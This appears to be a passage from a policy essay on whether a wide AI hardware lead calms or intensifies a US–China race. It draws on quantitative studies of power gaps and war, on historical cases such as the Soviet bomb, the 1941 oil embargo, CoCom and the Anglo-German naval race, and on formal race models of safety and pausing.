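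| Balancing and the security dilemma | Speed: laggard's effort rises. Precautions: fall on the lagging side. Agreement: laggard refuses to freeze its inferiority. | Speed: pressure eases. Precautions: recover. Agreement: easier between equals. | Speed: effort jumps. Precautions: fall. Agreement: talks stall. |
| Trade expectations | Speed: calm if the laggard expects to keep buying. Precautions: steady. Agreement: both value the trade. | All three depend on expected access more than on the gap. | Speed: crash programme. Precautions: come second. Agreement: needs a credible promise of supply. |
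| Weaponised interdependence | Speed: laggard starts building substitutes. Precautions: outsiders can monitor compute. Agreement: easier to verify. | Speed: leader loses its means of slowing the laggard. Precautions: harder to monitor. Agreement: harder to verify. | Speed: laggard slows, then substitutes arrive. Precautions: laggard hides its compute. Agreement: bargaining shifts to chips and minerals. |
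| Sabotage argument | Speed: leader slows if it fears attack. Precautions: security spending rises. Agreement: possible on limits to any bid for monopoly. | Speed: fear of monopoly fades, and so does the leader's reason to hold back. Precautions: less need to guard against attack. Agreement: less urgent. | Speed: attack likelier if the leader seems close to monopoly. Precautions: leader hides and hardens its data centres. Agreement: needs reassurance that denial undermines. |
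| Technology diffusion | Speed: little reason to hurry. Precautions: cheap. Agreement: easier, since being first matters less. | Little change in any of the three. | Speed: laggard's economy adopts AI more slowly. Precautions and agreement: no clear prediction. |

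## What earlier monopolies, embargoes and power gaps did

Most statistical tests of these theories count wars, which are easier to date than races. These tests bear on AI only indirectly, but they can show whether two rivals are more likely to go to war when they are equally strong or when one is far ahead.

### Power gaps and war

Organski and Kugler ran one of the first such tests in *The War Ledger*. They measured power by total economic output and compared pairs of the strongest states over successive periods of about twenty years between 1860 and 1975, which gave them 20 observations. There was no war in the four cases where one state was much stronger than the other, or in the six where the two were about equal and neither was overtaking. In the other ten, one state was overtaking the other, and five of those pairs went to war.

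By these figures, equality was dangerous only when one side was passing the other. But the sample is tiny. Organski and Kugler counted only four wars as big enough, so at least one war must have supplied more than one of the five pairs. *Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) found that power transitions are remarkably rare and that the evidence gives little support to the theory's main predictions. A 2016 Washington Monthly article, which draws on Lebow's data set of 94 modern wars, argues that the theory has cause and effect backwards, because wars produce transitions. The Second World War fits this argument, since it ruined Germany and Japan and left the United States and the Soviet Union far ahead of everyone else. The First World War fits it less well, because by most estimates Germany's economy had passed Britain's before 1914.

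Studies of every pair of countries have far more observations. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, covered all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, roughly 200,000 combinations of pair and year. Bremer measured a state's power by its average share of the world's population, city dwellers, energy use, iron and steel, soldiers and military spending. The study compared how strongly seven conditions affected the outbreak of war. Taken alone, a large difference in power had the weakest effect of the seven, as Ray (2005) points out in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*. It ranked fifth once Bremer allowed for the other conditions, and geographical closeness ranked first. Ray had trouble working out the direction of the effect, because Bremer writes in one passage that overwhelming superiority raises the risk of war, while the tables show it lowering the risk. Ray settled on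 the lower risk, which matches the abstract, where "absence of overwhelming preponderance" is listed among the dangerous conditions.

Later work mostly agrees that a wide gap goes with less conflict. Eleven of the models that Ray compared included the ratio between two states' capabilities. A larger gap went with less conflict in eight of them, had no clear link to conflict in two, and went with more conflict in one. These models mostly predict armed disputes, which include threats and shows of force, and Ray warns that disputes and wars often arise under different conditions.

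Ray mainly objects that researchers put too many control variables into their models at once, including some that are results of what they want to study. If a strong state prevents quarrels by drawing its weaker neighbour into an alliance, then in a model that holds alliances constant, the alliance will appear to have kept the peace and the difference in power will appear to have done little. The estimates also change a good deal with the list of controls. When Bremer added the presence of a world leader to the model in 1993, alliances, which had ranked second among the influences on war, no longer had a measurable effect.

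*Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* (Lemke, 1995) concluded that many independent studies of pairs of states connect parity with war, while studies of the whole international system show no consistent relationship. *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (Lemke and Suzanne Werner, 1996) tried to measure dissatisfaction as well as power, treating an unusually rapid military build-up as a sign that a challenger was determined to change the existing order. Among the major powers and a smaller set of regional rivals, it found that war became significantly more likely when the challenger reached parity and was also arming faster than the dominant state. This measure is weak because a government that already expects a war will arm quickly whatever it thinks of the international order, so the build-up may be the first stage of the war rather than evidence of its cause.

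At the level of the whole system, J. David Singer and colleagues found in 1972 that concentrated power went with more war among the great powers in the nineteenth century and with less in the twentieth. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, offered a way to reconcile such results. The usual index of concentration for N major powers, where s is each one's share of their combined capabilities, is

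√[(Σs² − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

The concentration index is 0 when all the powers are equal and 1 when a single state holds all the power. With five powers, it is 0.25 if one holds 40 percent and the others 15 percent each, and 0.75 if one holds 80 percent and the others 5 percent each. Balance-of-power theory predicts that wars become more frequent as the index rises, and preponderance theory predicts that they become less frequent. Mansfield found that wars were most frequent at intermediate concentrations and rarer at both ends. The effect of inequality also depended on the number of major powers, so the result may not apply to a contest between two.

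If the inverted U holds for AI, the worst case is a leader that is clearly ahead but can still be caught. Nobody knows how large a lead in compute that would be, and Mansfield's scale measures national strength in general.

Theorists also disagree about what the data should show. Powell (1996) observed that claims about power and war generally lacked formal foundations, and that two models meant to provide them reached different conclusions. In Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman's model, war is least likely when power is uneven. In James Fearon's, the distribution of power makes no difference, because a stronger state demands more and its weaker opponent concedes more. In Powell's own model, war is most likely when a state's share of the benefits is out of line with its power. By that reasoning, one bloc's dominance of AI hardware is safe as long as China's share of international benefits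 roughly matches its power, so the size of the hardware gap alone doesn't determine the risk of war.

In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) reviewed four decades of power transition research by a standard taken from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He held that a healthy research programme keeps producing new, testable predictions, while a degenerating one mostly patches its failures. DiCicco and Levy judged the programme healthy on the whole, but they saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of when the wars come, who starts them and what mechanism drives them. A government deciding whether to deny a rival chips would need to know all three.

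War data also leave out most of what matters in a race. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads without fighting each other, so a list of wars would make that period look calm. The data also omit precautions. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler examined something closer to racing, American and Soviet spending on nuclear weapons, and found that each side's own earlier spending predicted its budget better than the other side's did. If that is right, some of what looks like racing is the routine budget growth of a large organisation. *Why Nations Still Fight* (2026) covers more recent years, with data on all significant uses of armed force between states since 1945, including interventions, but it too records only uses of force. Individual cases are more useful for studying effort, precautions and agreements.

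### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had the bomb, but its arsenal was small, with a few dozen bombs at most in 1947 and well over a hundred in 1949.

Washington also tried to deny the Soviet Union the means of catching up. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy the world's best uranium ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo. In March 1945 American bombers wrecked a uranium plant that Soviet forces were about to capture at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union had so little good ore that it might need as long as twenty years to catch up.

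Soviet physicists had been working on a bomb under Igor Kurchatov since 1943, but with few people and little uranium. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin handed the project to a special committee that could claim almost any resource in the country. Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, led it. The CIA later estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the project by 1950, many of them prisoners. Soviet teams collected about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany and opened mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe, often on poor ore. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and they copied it for their first bomb.

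The plutonium came from a plant in the Urals now called Mayak. Its first reactor started in June 1948, and within months the aluminium linings of its channels were corroding. A careful repair would have meant a long shutdown and the loss of scarce uranium. Managers instead had workers pull out about 39,000 radioactive uranium slugs so that the good ones could go back in. Kurchatov helped to sort them. Reactor workers received an average of roughly 940 millisieverts of radiation in 1949, more than forty times the yearly average that international guidelines now allow. Between 1949 and 1956 the plant also poured about 76 million cubic metres of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from. About 124,000 people lived in the areas the contamination reached.

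Mayak is probably the clearest historical example of a laggard dropping precautions, but the American monopoly explains only some of it. The monopoly helps explain the hurried unloading of the reactor, since Beria wanted a bomb as soon as possible and a year's delay would have been dangerous for everyone involved. But most of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951, after the monopoly had ended and while the Soviet Union was building up a stockpile. Stalin's government also treated miners and construction workers brutally in industries where it had no foreign lead to overcome. The United States was careless too, even though it was ahead. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown compared Mayak with its American counterpart at Hanford, Washington, and found secrecy and large radioactive releases at both. In December 1949, engineers at Hanford deliberately released a cloud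 of radioactive iodine to practise detecting Soviet plants.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not produce an agreement to control them. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's appointee, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onwards. No country could veto punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that countries should first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss control, which would have left the United States disarmed with no means of checking Soviet compliance. At the end of the year the UN commission adopted Baruch's report by ten votes to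 none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have worked. Critics of Baruch blame the veto clause and the decision to test two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. Others doubt that any offer could have succeeded, because Stalin would not accept foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and had already committed the country to building a bomb.

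Some people now hope to repeat Baruch's attempt with more leverage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead in AI, spend part of its lead on safety and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes China would not attack first or refuse the terms, and that Washington would want safety once it was winning. They also think plans for an international monopoly over advanced AI face some of the same obstacles as Baruch's. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963 and long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer to parity than in Baruch's time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came between these agreements,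 but it mainly bound states without nuclear weapons.

The Soviet atomic programme might have run more slowly without the American monopoly. David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history, that Stalin did not grasp the bomb's political importance until Hiroshima. The timing supports this, since Soviet spies had been reporting on the American project for years but the programme's great expansion came only in August 1945. Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) went further and argued that American leaders used the bomb partly to intimidate Moscow. On that view, an early approach to Stalin, like the one Secretary of War Henry Stimson recommended in September 1945, might have made the Soviet programme less urgent. Holloway doubted this, arguing that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had been more open, just as he wanted rockets, jet aircraft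 and radar.

Much of this dispute depends on the comparison. If nobody had built a bomb, the Soviet project would almost certainly have stayed small for longer. If the United States had built one and offered to share control, Stalin would probably still have ordered a bomb at top speed. Holloway also thought that uranium supply influenced the date of the first Soviet test more than any other factor. The monopoly thus seems to explain the size of the programme, and scarce uranium its pace. Denial may have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two, but it did not start the race, and Groves's guess that the Soviets would need twenty years was badly wrong.

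The leader's behaviour fits the view that a wide gap calms racing. In 1946 the managers at Hanford shut down one of their three reactors to preserve it, and production was slow for the next two years. Truman ordered a large expansion and work on the hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet test.

### The oil embargo on Japan

In 1941 the United States made about ten times as much steel as Japan and supplied roughly four fifths of Japan's oil. In response to Japan's war in China, Washington had been tightening export controls since 1938, first on aircraft and then on aviation fuel and scrap iron. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's money in the United States, so Japan needed permission to spend it.

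Historians still dispute Roosevelt's intentions. Jonathan Utley argued in *Going to War with Japan* (1985) that the president had meant to keep some oil flowing, and that Dean Acheson and other officials turned the freeze into a complete embargo by never approving the payments. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thought that Roosevelt knew and approved, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Either way, Japan could apply for oil under the licensing system but never got any. Japanese planners could learn more from officials' daily decisions than from the formal rules, and the same is true of chip licences.

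Japan had already tried to escape its dependence on imported oil. A 1937 plan called for factories to make about two million kilolitres of synthetic fuel a year from coal within seven years. They produced only a small fraction of that, because the process needed steel, catalysts and experience that Japan lacked. After the United States froze Japanese assets in 1941, there was no time to try again. The navy was burning about 400 tonnes of oil an hour, and the country had enough for perhaps eighteen months of war. Japan's leaders chose to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet so that it could not interfere.

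They did this despite warnings. In August 1941, young officials at a government institute in Tokyo played out a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. General Tojo, soon to be prime minister, dismissed the exercise on the grounds that real wars do not go according to plan. The leaders accepted a risk that they would have rejected if waiting had not looked worse, though this is not an exact parallel to skipping safety tests.

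The two governments came fairly close to a temporary deal. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, and American officials drafted a reply that would have allowed limited supplies for three months. The secretary of state, Cordell Hull, dropped the draft after China and Britain objected, and instead asked Japan to withdraw from China. Japan attacked on 7 December.

Scott Sagan argued in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that the embargo pushed Japanese leaders into a gamble that was reasonable given how bad their other choices were. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traced the conflict further back, to the army's determination after the First World War to make Japan self-sufficient by conquest. The two accounts are largely compatible. Japan would probably have continued to expand without the embargo, but it would have had no pressing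 reason to attack the United States in December 1941 if oil had still been arriving. The American terms for ending the embargo also mattered, because no Japanese cabinet of the time could have accepted them and survived.

### CoCom and Soviet computing

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris that eventually had 17 members. It kept lists of goods its members agreed not to sell, and any member could block an exception. CoCom is the closest precedent for today's chip controls because it covered computers, chips and the machines to make them.

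The Soviet Union was a serious competitor when CoCom began. Sergei Lebedev's team built one of the fastest computers in Europe in the early 1950s, and the government later founded a city for microelectronics, Zelenograd, outside Moscow. But Western estimates put the Soviet lag at two to four years in chips around 1960, and at five to ten years in many types of computer by the mid-1980s. The Soviet effort was a crash programme of sorts, with ample money and political support, but it fell further behind for three decades.

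It is hard to say how much of that CoCom caused. Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), put much of the blame on the Soviet decision to copy. Soviet ministers told their engineers to reproduce American chips exactly, and in the late 1960s they also chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers. A copied chip was out of date by the time a factory could make it reliably, and because performance doubled every couple of years, a chip that was a few years late was several times worse. The Soviet Union also had no consumer market to pay for mass production, and its factory managers had little reason to care about faulty chips as long as they met their quotas. Under the same embargo, Soviet industry did well in rockets and nuclear weapons, for which a few thousand excellent items were enough.

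Western export controls made these problems harder to solve. Spies obtained many Western machines, but stolen machines came without spare parts, maintenance or the engineers who knew how to run them. Some leaks were still serious. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers, and American officials learned of it years later. It seems likely that the Soviet economy would have lagged in computing anyway and that CoCom stopped it from catching up by buying Western technology.

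Little evidence suggests that Soviet engineers dropped safety measures to catch up in computing, but relying on stolen technology carried its own risk. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in 2004 that the CIA had let Soviet agents steal sabotaged control software, and that this software caused a Siberian gas pipeline to explode in 1982. Former Soviet officials deny that it happened, and nobody has produced documents that settle the matter.

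The CoCom embargo did not prevent the superpowers from signing arms control treaties in 1972, 1987 and 1991. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that technological isolation helped bring about the later ones. In their account, Soviet leaders saw that they could not keep up in electronics without Western firms, and retreat became the easier course. Robert English replied that the same decline could have made a different leader more hostile, and that Gorbachev's ideas made the difference. The lag was just as plain under Gorbachev's predecessors, which supports English's view. Even so, the Soviet case is the best historical evidence that a rival may respond to a long technology embargo by giving way.

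### The Anglo-German naval race

Around 1900 Britain had more than twice as many battleships as Germany. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned a German fleet that would be smaller than Britain's but strong enough that Britain, even if it won a battle, would lose too many ships to face its other rivals. He wanted this risk to make Britain treat Germany with respect.

Britain did not keep Germany from getting anything it needed to build battleships. Germany had its own steel and shipyards, and British battleships used armour made by a process that the German firm Krupp had invented and licensed abroad. The naval race is therefore a good test of the effect of a lead when the leader isn't keeping a rival from the means to catch up.

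In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much better than earlier ones that Britain's large lead in older ships lost much of its value. Germany was now only a few new ships behind, and both sides sped up. Germany raised its plans to four large ships a year in 1908. The British Admiralty suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, and in 1909, after a press campaign, the government approved eight in a single year. In 1912 Germany had roughly half as many of the new ships as in the highest British forecast.

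After that, the gap widened again. Britain could raise income tax, while Germany's central government depended largely on duties on consumer goods and had to ask a reluctant parliament for more. Winston Churchill, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1911, announced in 1912 that Britain would lay down two ships for every one Germany added to its programme. By then Germany's generals wanted the money for the army, because France and Russia were growing stronger. In 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept sixteen British battleships for every ten German ones. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had 17 or 18.

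Britain and Germany did not sign a naval treaty before the First World War. In 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to discuss one, but Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused. Germany slowed its naval building anyway, without inspectors or a formal limit. The two countries still went to war in 1914, over the Balkans and Belgium, so the end of the naval race did not make them safe from each other.

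Historians such as Paul Kennedy treat the German fleet as a main cause of Britain's turn towards France and Russia. Nicholas Lambert and Jon Sumida have argued since the 1980s that British naval policy had at least as much to do with cost, new technology and threats to trade as with Germany. If they are right, the British build-up was less a reaction to Germany than it appears, although German planners still had to take its size into account.

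Britain had the larger fleet but took fewer precautions with explosives than Germany. To fire faster, many British crews kept the doors between the guns and the magazines open and stacked explosive charges outside the magazines. Three British battlecruisers blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The Germans had tightened their handling of charges after a fire nearly destroyed the *Seydlitz* in 1915. These were wartime habits, so they are weak evidence about the race before the war, but they show that an advantage in numbers does not make the leader careful.

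### What the four cases have in common

| | American bomb, 1945–1949 | Oil embargo, 1941 | CoCom, 1949–1994 | Naval race, 1898–1913 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead | Four years | About tenfold in steel | A few years in chips, then five to ten | More than twofold, nearly erased in 1906, then rebuilt |
| Denial | Uranium and know-how | Oil and money | Computers, chips and tools | None |
| Did the rival speed up? | Yes, enormously | No time to; it went to war | Yes, and fell further behind | Yes when the gap was small, then it gave up |
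| Precautions | Very poor at Mayak, often poor at Hanford | Leaders ignored warnings of defeat | No clear change | Poor on the leading side in wartime |
| Agreement | None during the monopoly | Talks failed | Several treaties, with the embargo in place | Tacit restraint, no treaty |

Four cases cannot prove much, and people remember these four because the outcomes were dramatic. Denial alone clearly does not determine the result, since it preceded a successful crash programme, a war and a long decline. The rival's options seem to have mattered more. The Soviet Union could find other uranium, and one working bomb would change its position. Japan could not make oil but could take it by force. Soviet chipmakers could neither buy nor seize what they lacked. Germany could build ships, but it stopped because Britain could always build more and the German army needed the money.

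Both sides tended to race faster when the gap between them was closing, as they did after 1906 and after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. This fits power transition theory better than the idea that a rough balance eases a rivalry. But the history of arms control fits the second idea better, because the superpowers began to limit their arsenals as they approached parity. A leading power that wants both calm and a treaty may therefore find that the two are most likely at different gaps in power.

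### How chips differ from bombs, oil and ships

A country that can deliver a few nuclear bombs has a deterrent, even if its rival has a hundred times as many. No one has identified a similar threshold for compute. A laggard that doubles its supply is still behind if the leader has doubled too, which makes AI more like the naval race. But someone who expects AI to start improving itself may believe that such a threshold exists, and would then have Stalin's reasons to hurry.

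Espionage also helped the Soviet Union more with the bomb than with chips. Fuchs could hand over most of what mattered about a bomb in documents, but Soviet engineers with stolen chip machines still could not run a good factory. China's position on hardware is closer to that of the Soviet chipmakers at Zelenograd, while its position on AI models is closer to that of Kurchatov's bomb project, because a spy can copy a model. Rendall and colleagues argue that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let developers build very powerful systems on widely available hardware. If so, the delay from denying a rival chips will shrink over time.

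An oil embargo hurts a navy as soon as its reserves run low, but chips work for years. A country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has, and it falls behind gradually as others buy better ones. Its leaders therefore have more time to look for alternatives and are less likely to make a desperate decision within months than Japan's were after the 1941 oil embargo. They would also gain less by seizing chip factories than Japan expected to gain by seizing oil fields.

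CoCom's success is a poor guide to what will happen to China. The Soviet Union traded little with the West and had almost no commercial electronics industry. China makes much of the world's electronics, has large private firms that want chips, and can withhold minerals that the other side needs. If the Soviet Union lagged mainly because of its economy, China does not share that handicap. The record is more encouraging for the United States if the main cause was denial of technology, because chipmaking tools are harder to copy now than in 1970.

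Battleships were easy to count and took two or three years to build, yet Britain's 1909 forecast of Germany's fleet in 1912 was far too high. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. Similar mistakes should therefore be more common with AI.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States and China are yet in a race like the nuclear one. They see less secrecy and looser control of technology than in the 1940s, and little public sign that China is trying to be first to superintelligence. They fear that Americans who insist there is a race will persuade Beijing to join one. Washington also has a stake in Chinese precautions that it never had in those of Beria's nuclear programme, because haste at the Mayak plutonium plant harmed mainly Soviet workers and villagers.

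## Models of how a lead changes safety choices

History alone cannot separate the effect of a lead from the effect of hostility, because nobody can rerun the 1940s with a smaller American lead or a less hostile Stalin. Race models are small mathematical games that let researchers separate the two by changing one condition and holding the others fixed. The modellers choose most of the numbers, so the results cannot give the real chance of an AI disaster, but they show what someone has to assume to conclude that a wide lead calms a race.

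Most race models have two players, usually states or companies. Each has a level of capability, meaning everything that helps it build the technology, including compute. Each also decides how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, but a careless winner may cause a disaster that hurts both sides. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

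### The gap between first and second place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the first such model for AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins safely, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

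When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The reason is that a laggard can undercut a leader who is too careful. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win by going just below 0.4. That would be worth nearly 0.4 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.1 (a 50 percent chance of something it values at 0.2). The leader therefore has to lower its own safety until undercutting no longer pays, which happens at 0.125. It still wins, but with an 87.5 percent chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.6 the leader can stop at 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster, and from a gap of 0.8 it can take every precaution.

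The model measures a lead against the delay that full safety precautions would cause, so the same number of months can be a wide or narrow lead. If full precautions would delay a model by twelve months, the American lead, which Wang estimated at six to nine months, is a gap of 0.5 to 0.75. The leader could then be completely safe at an enmity of 0.5, but its safety level would be only 0.5 to 0.75 at an enmity of 1. If full precautions took three months, the same lead would be enough for complete safety at any enmity the model allows. The safety rules now under discussion would probably cause a shorter delay than that, if Astral Codex Ten's estimate of 1 to 2 percent is roughly right. But nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligent system safe, and a nine-month lead might cover very little of that time.

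In this model, a wider gap never makes the race more dangerous. This result depends on the rule that the higher score always wins, which means the laggard never finishes and its carelessness harms nobody. If a laggard could win by luck, its safety choices would matter a great deal.

### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives the laggard that chance. In its model, two states learn about a technology, and each has a fixed probability of moving up a level of knowledge in every period. A state can wait or deploy what it has. The most powerful version it can build is also the one it understands least, and so the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third and highest level can deploy the technology with no risk. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by the enmity, which is always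 below 1, so both would rather lose than share a disaster.

In a simplified version of the model, the leader is about to win and the laggard must choose whether to wait or deploy at once. If it waits, it loses the race and suffers a loss equal to the full enmity. If it deploys, it has a 39 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly, after which the leader wins anyway. Counting a disaster as a loss of 1, the expected loss from deploying is 0.11 plus half the enmity, so deploying is the better choice whenever enmity is above 0.22. A weaker laggard, with a 4 percent chance of winning and the same 11 percent chance of disaster, would deploy only if enmity were above 0.73.

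The full game has the same pattern. A laggard that is far behind, or not very hostile, waits. If it catches up, the shared risk rises because it now has something worth deploying. A capable and hostile laggard gambles. If it catches up, the risk falls because it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of disaster on each attempt drops from 11 percent to 1 percent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a consistent result, with participants who were behind choosing the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

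A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful. The leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster, so both sides take risks they would not have taken without a rival.

If this is right, denying chips to a laggard reduces the risk when it leaves the laggard no hope of catching up, but increases it when the laggard still has a realistic chance. A China that is six to nine months behind in AI models looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders might make such a race safer by helping either the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead. They warn against reading this as general advice, because it may be more effective to lower enmity, for example through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying the technology. In their model, more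 enmity never reduces the risk.

They also found that sharing safety research can raise the total risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither side deploys its most powerful version if the chance of disaster is above about 20 percent. If researchers get the chance below about 17 percent, both sides deploy that version at every stage of the race, and the total risk goes up. Further improvements bring it down again. Between bitter enemies, who would deploy early anyway, safer technology is more likely to help from the start. So a leader that shares safety methods with a rival is less likely to raise the total risk if the two are already racing hard, or if the method is very good.

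### Learning how wide the gap is

A gap can discourage a laggard only if the laggard knows about it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model of Armstrong and colleagues to compare states that know the gap with states that have to guess. They also let luck affect who wins, with less influence the more decisive the race is. A side whose performance is 0.2 better wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73 percent at 5, and 98 percent at 20. Disaster risk mostly rises with decisiveness, because skipping a precaution then raises a side's odds of winning by more.

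States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In the paper's main example, the calming effect is larger when decisiveness is below about 6, so public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does. Above 6, public knowledge makes it more dangerous.

The original model leaves out luck, which is why information about capabilities raises the risk so much in it. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as full safety would set a team back. The model's formulas then give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

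Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate count might have slowed the Americans down. In the space race, information had the opposite effect. Sputnik showed everyone in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and Washington hurried to launch its own satellite. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model and do not test it. The missile case also shows more about how fast the Americans built than how carefully.

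Anyone can run the same tests on American and Chinese AI models, and the results are fairly close. The gap in compute is wider, but smuggling and remote rental make it harder for rivals to measure. The more visible gap in model performance is therefore more likely to encourage racing. If more compute reliably produces better models, the race is very decisive, and anyone who believes hardware will settle the contest should also believe that a narrow gap is especially dangerous.

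The same paper considers a race in which the loser's system can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the laggard chooses 0.15. The laggard's low safety level is harmless if it never deploys anything. Overall risk rises as the loser's choices count more towards the outcome, partly because each side benefits less from its own care. Chinese and American labs both release models whether or not they are ahead, so a wide lead may make the leader careful without protecting the world from the other side's mistakes.

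### Whether the leader pauses

So far each side has chosen how careful to be while continuing to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, gave two states a blunter choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A state that races and wins loses control of the system with a probability of 15 percent, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A winner that paused is completely safe. There are four possible outcomes:

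- Both states pause.
- Both states race.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would race otherwise (a trust problem).
- The leader pauses while the laggard races.

Which one follows depends mainly on C, the cost of losing control. The unit is the value of a safe win, so at a C of 2 a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

C ≥ W × (1 − exp(−B)) × q ÷ (1 − s) − 1

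and it will pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ s × W × (exp(B) − 1) × q ÷ (1 − s) − 1.

Here s is the safety level of a state that races (0.85), and W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty about who will win, so B is 1.5 when the uncertainty is 0.1. The last term, q, is the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice.

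At parity q is 0.5 for both. Each state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is at least 1.59, and pauses even against a racing one if C is at least 8.86. Now let one side be ahead by 0.3, which is twice the head start that a state gains by racing. The leader's chance of losing falls to about 5 percent, and both of its thresholds drop below zero, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard joins the pause only if C is at least 3.93. (If the leader raced, the laggard would hold out until 17.8.) The equations give these outcomes and chances of disaster:

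| Cost of losing control (C) | At parity | With a gap of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.59 | Both race: 15% | Leader pauses, laggard races: 2.7% |
| 1.59 to 3.93 | Trust problem: 0% if both pause, 15% if both race | Leader pauses, laggard races: 2.7% |
| 3.93 to 8.86 | Trust problem: 0% if both pause, 15% if both race | Both pause: 0% |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause: 0% | Both pause: 0% |

In this table, the wide gap does well at avoiding a disaster. Whether it is better than parity for reaching a mutual pause depends on C. When C is between 1.59 and 3.93, two equals could both pause if they trusted each other, but a laggard that is far behind refuses to pause. Even then, parity is safer only if the chance that the equals trust each other is above about 82 percent. When C is above 3.93, the wide gap removes the trust problem because the laggard knows that the leader will pause anyway.

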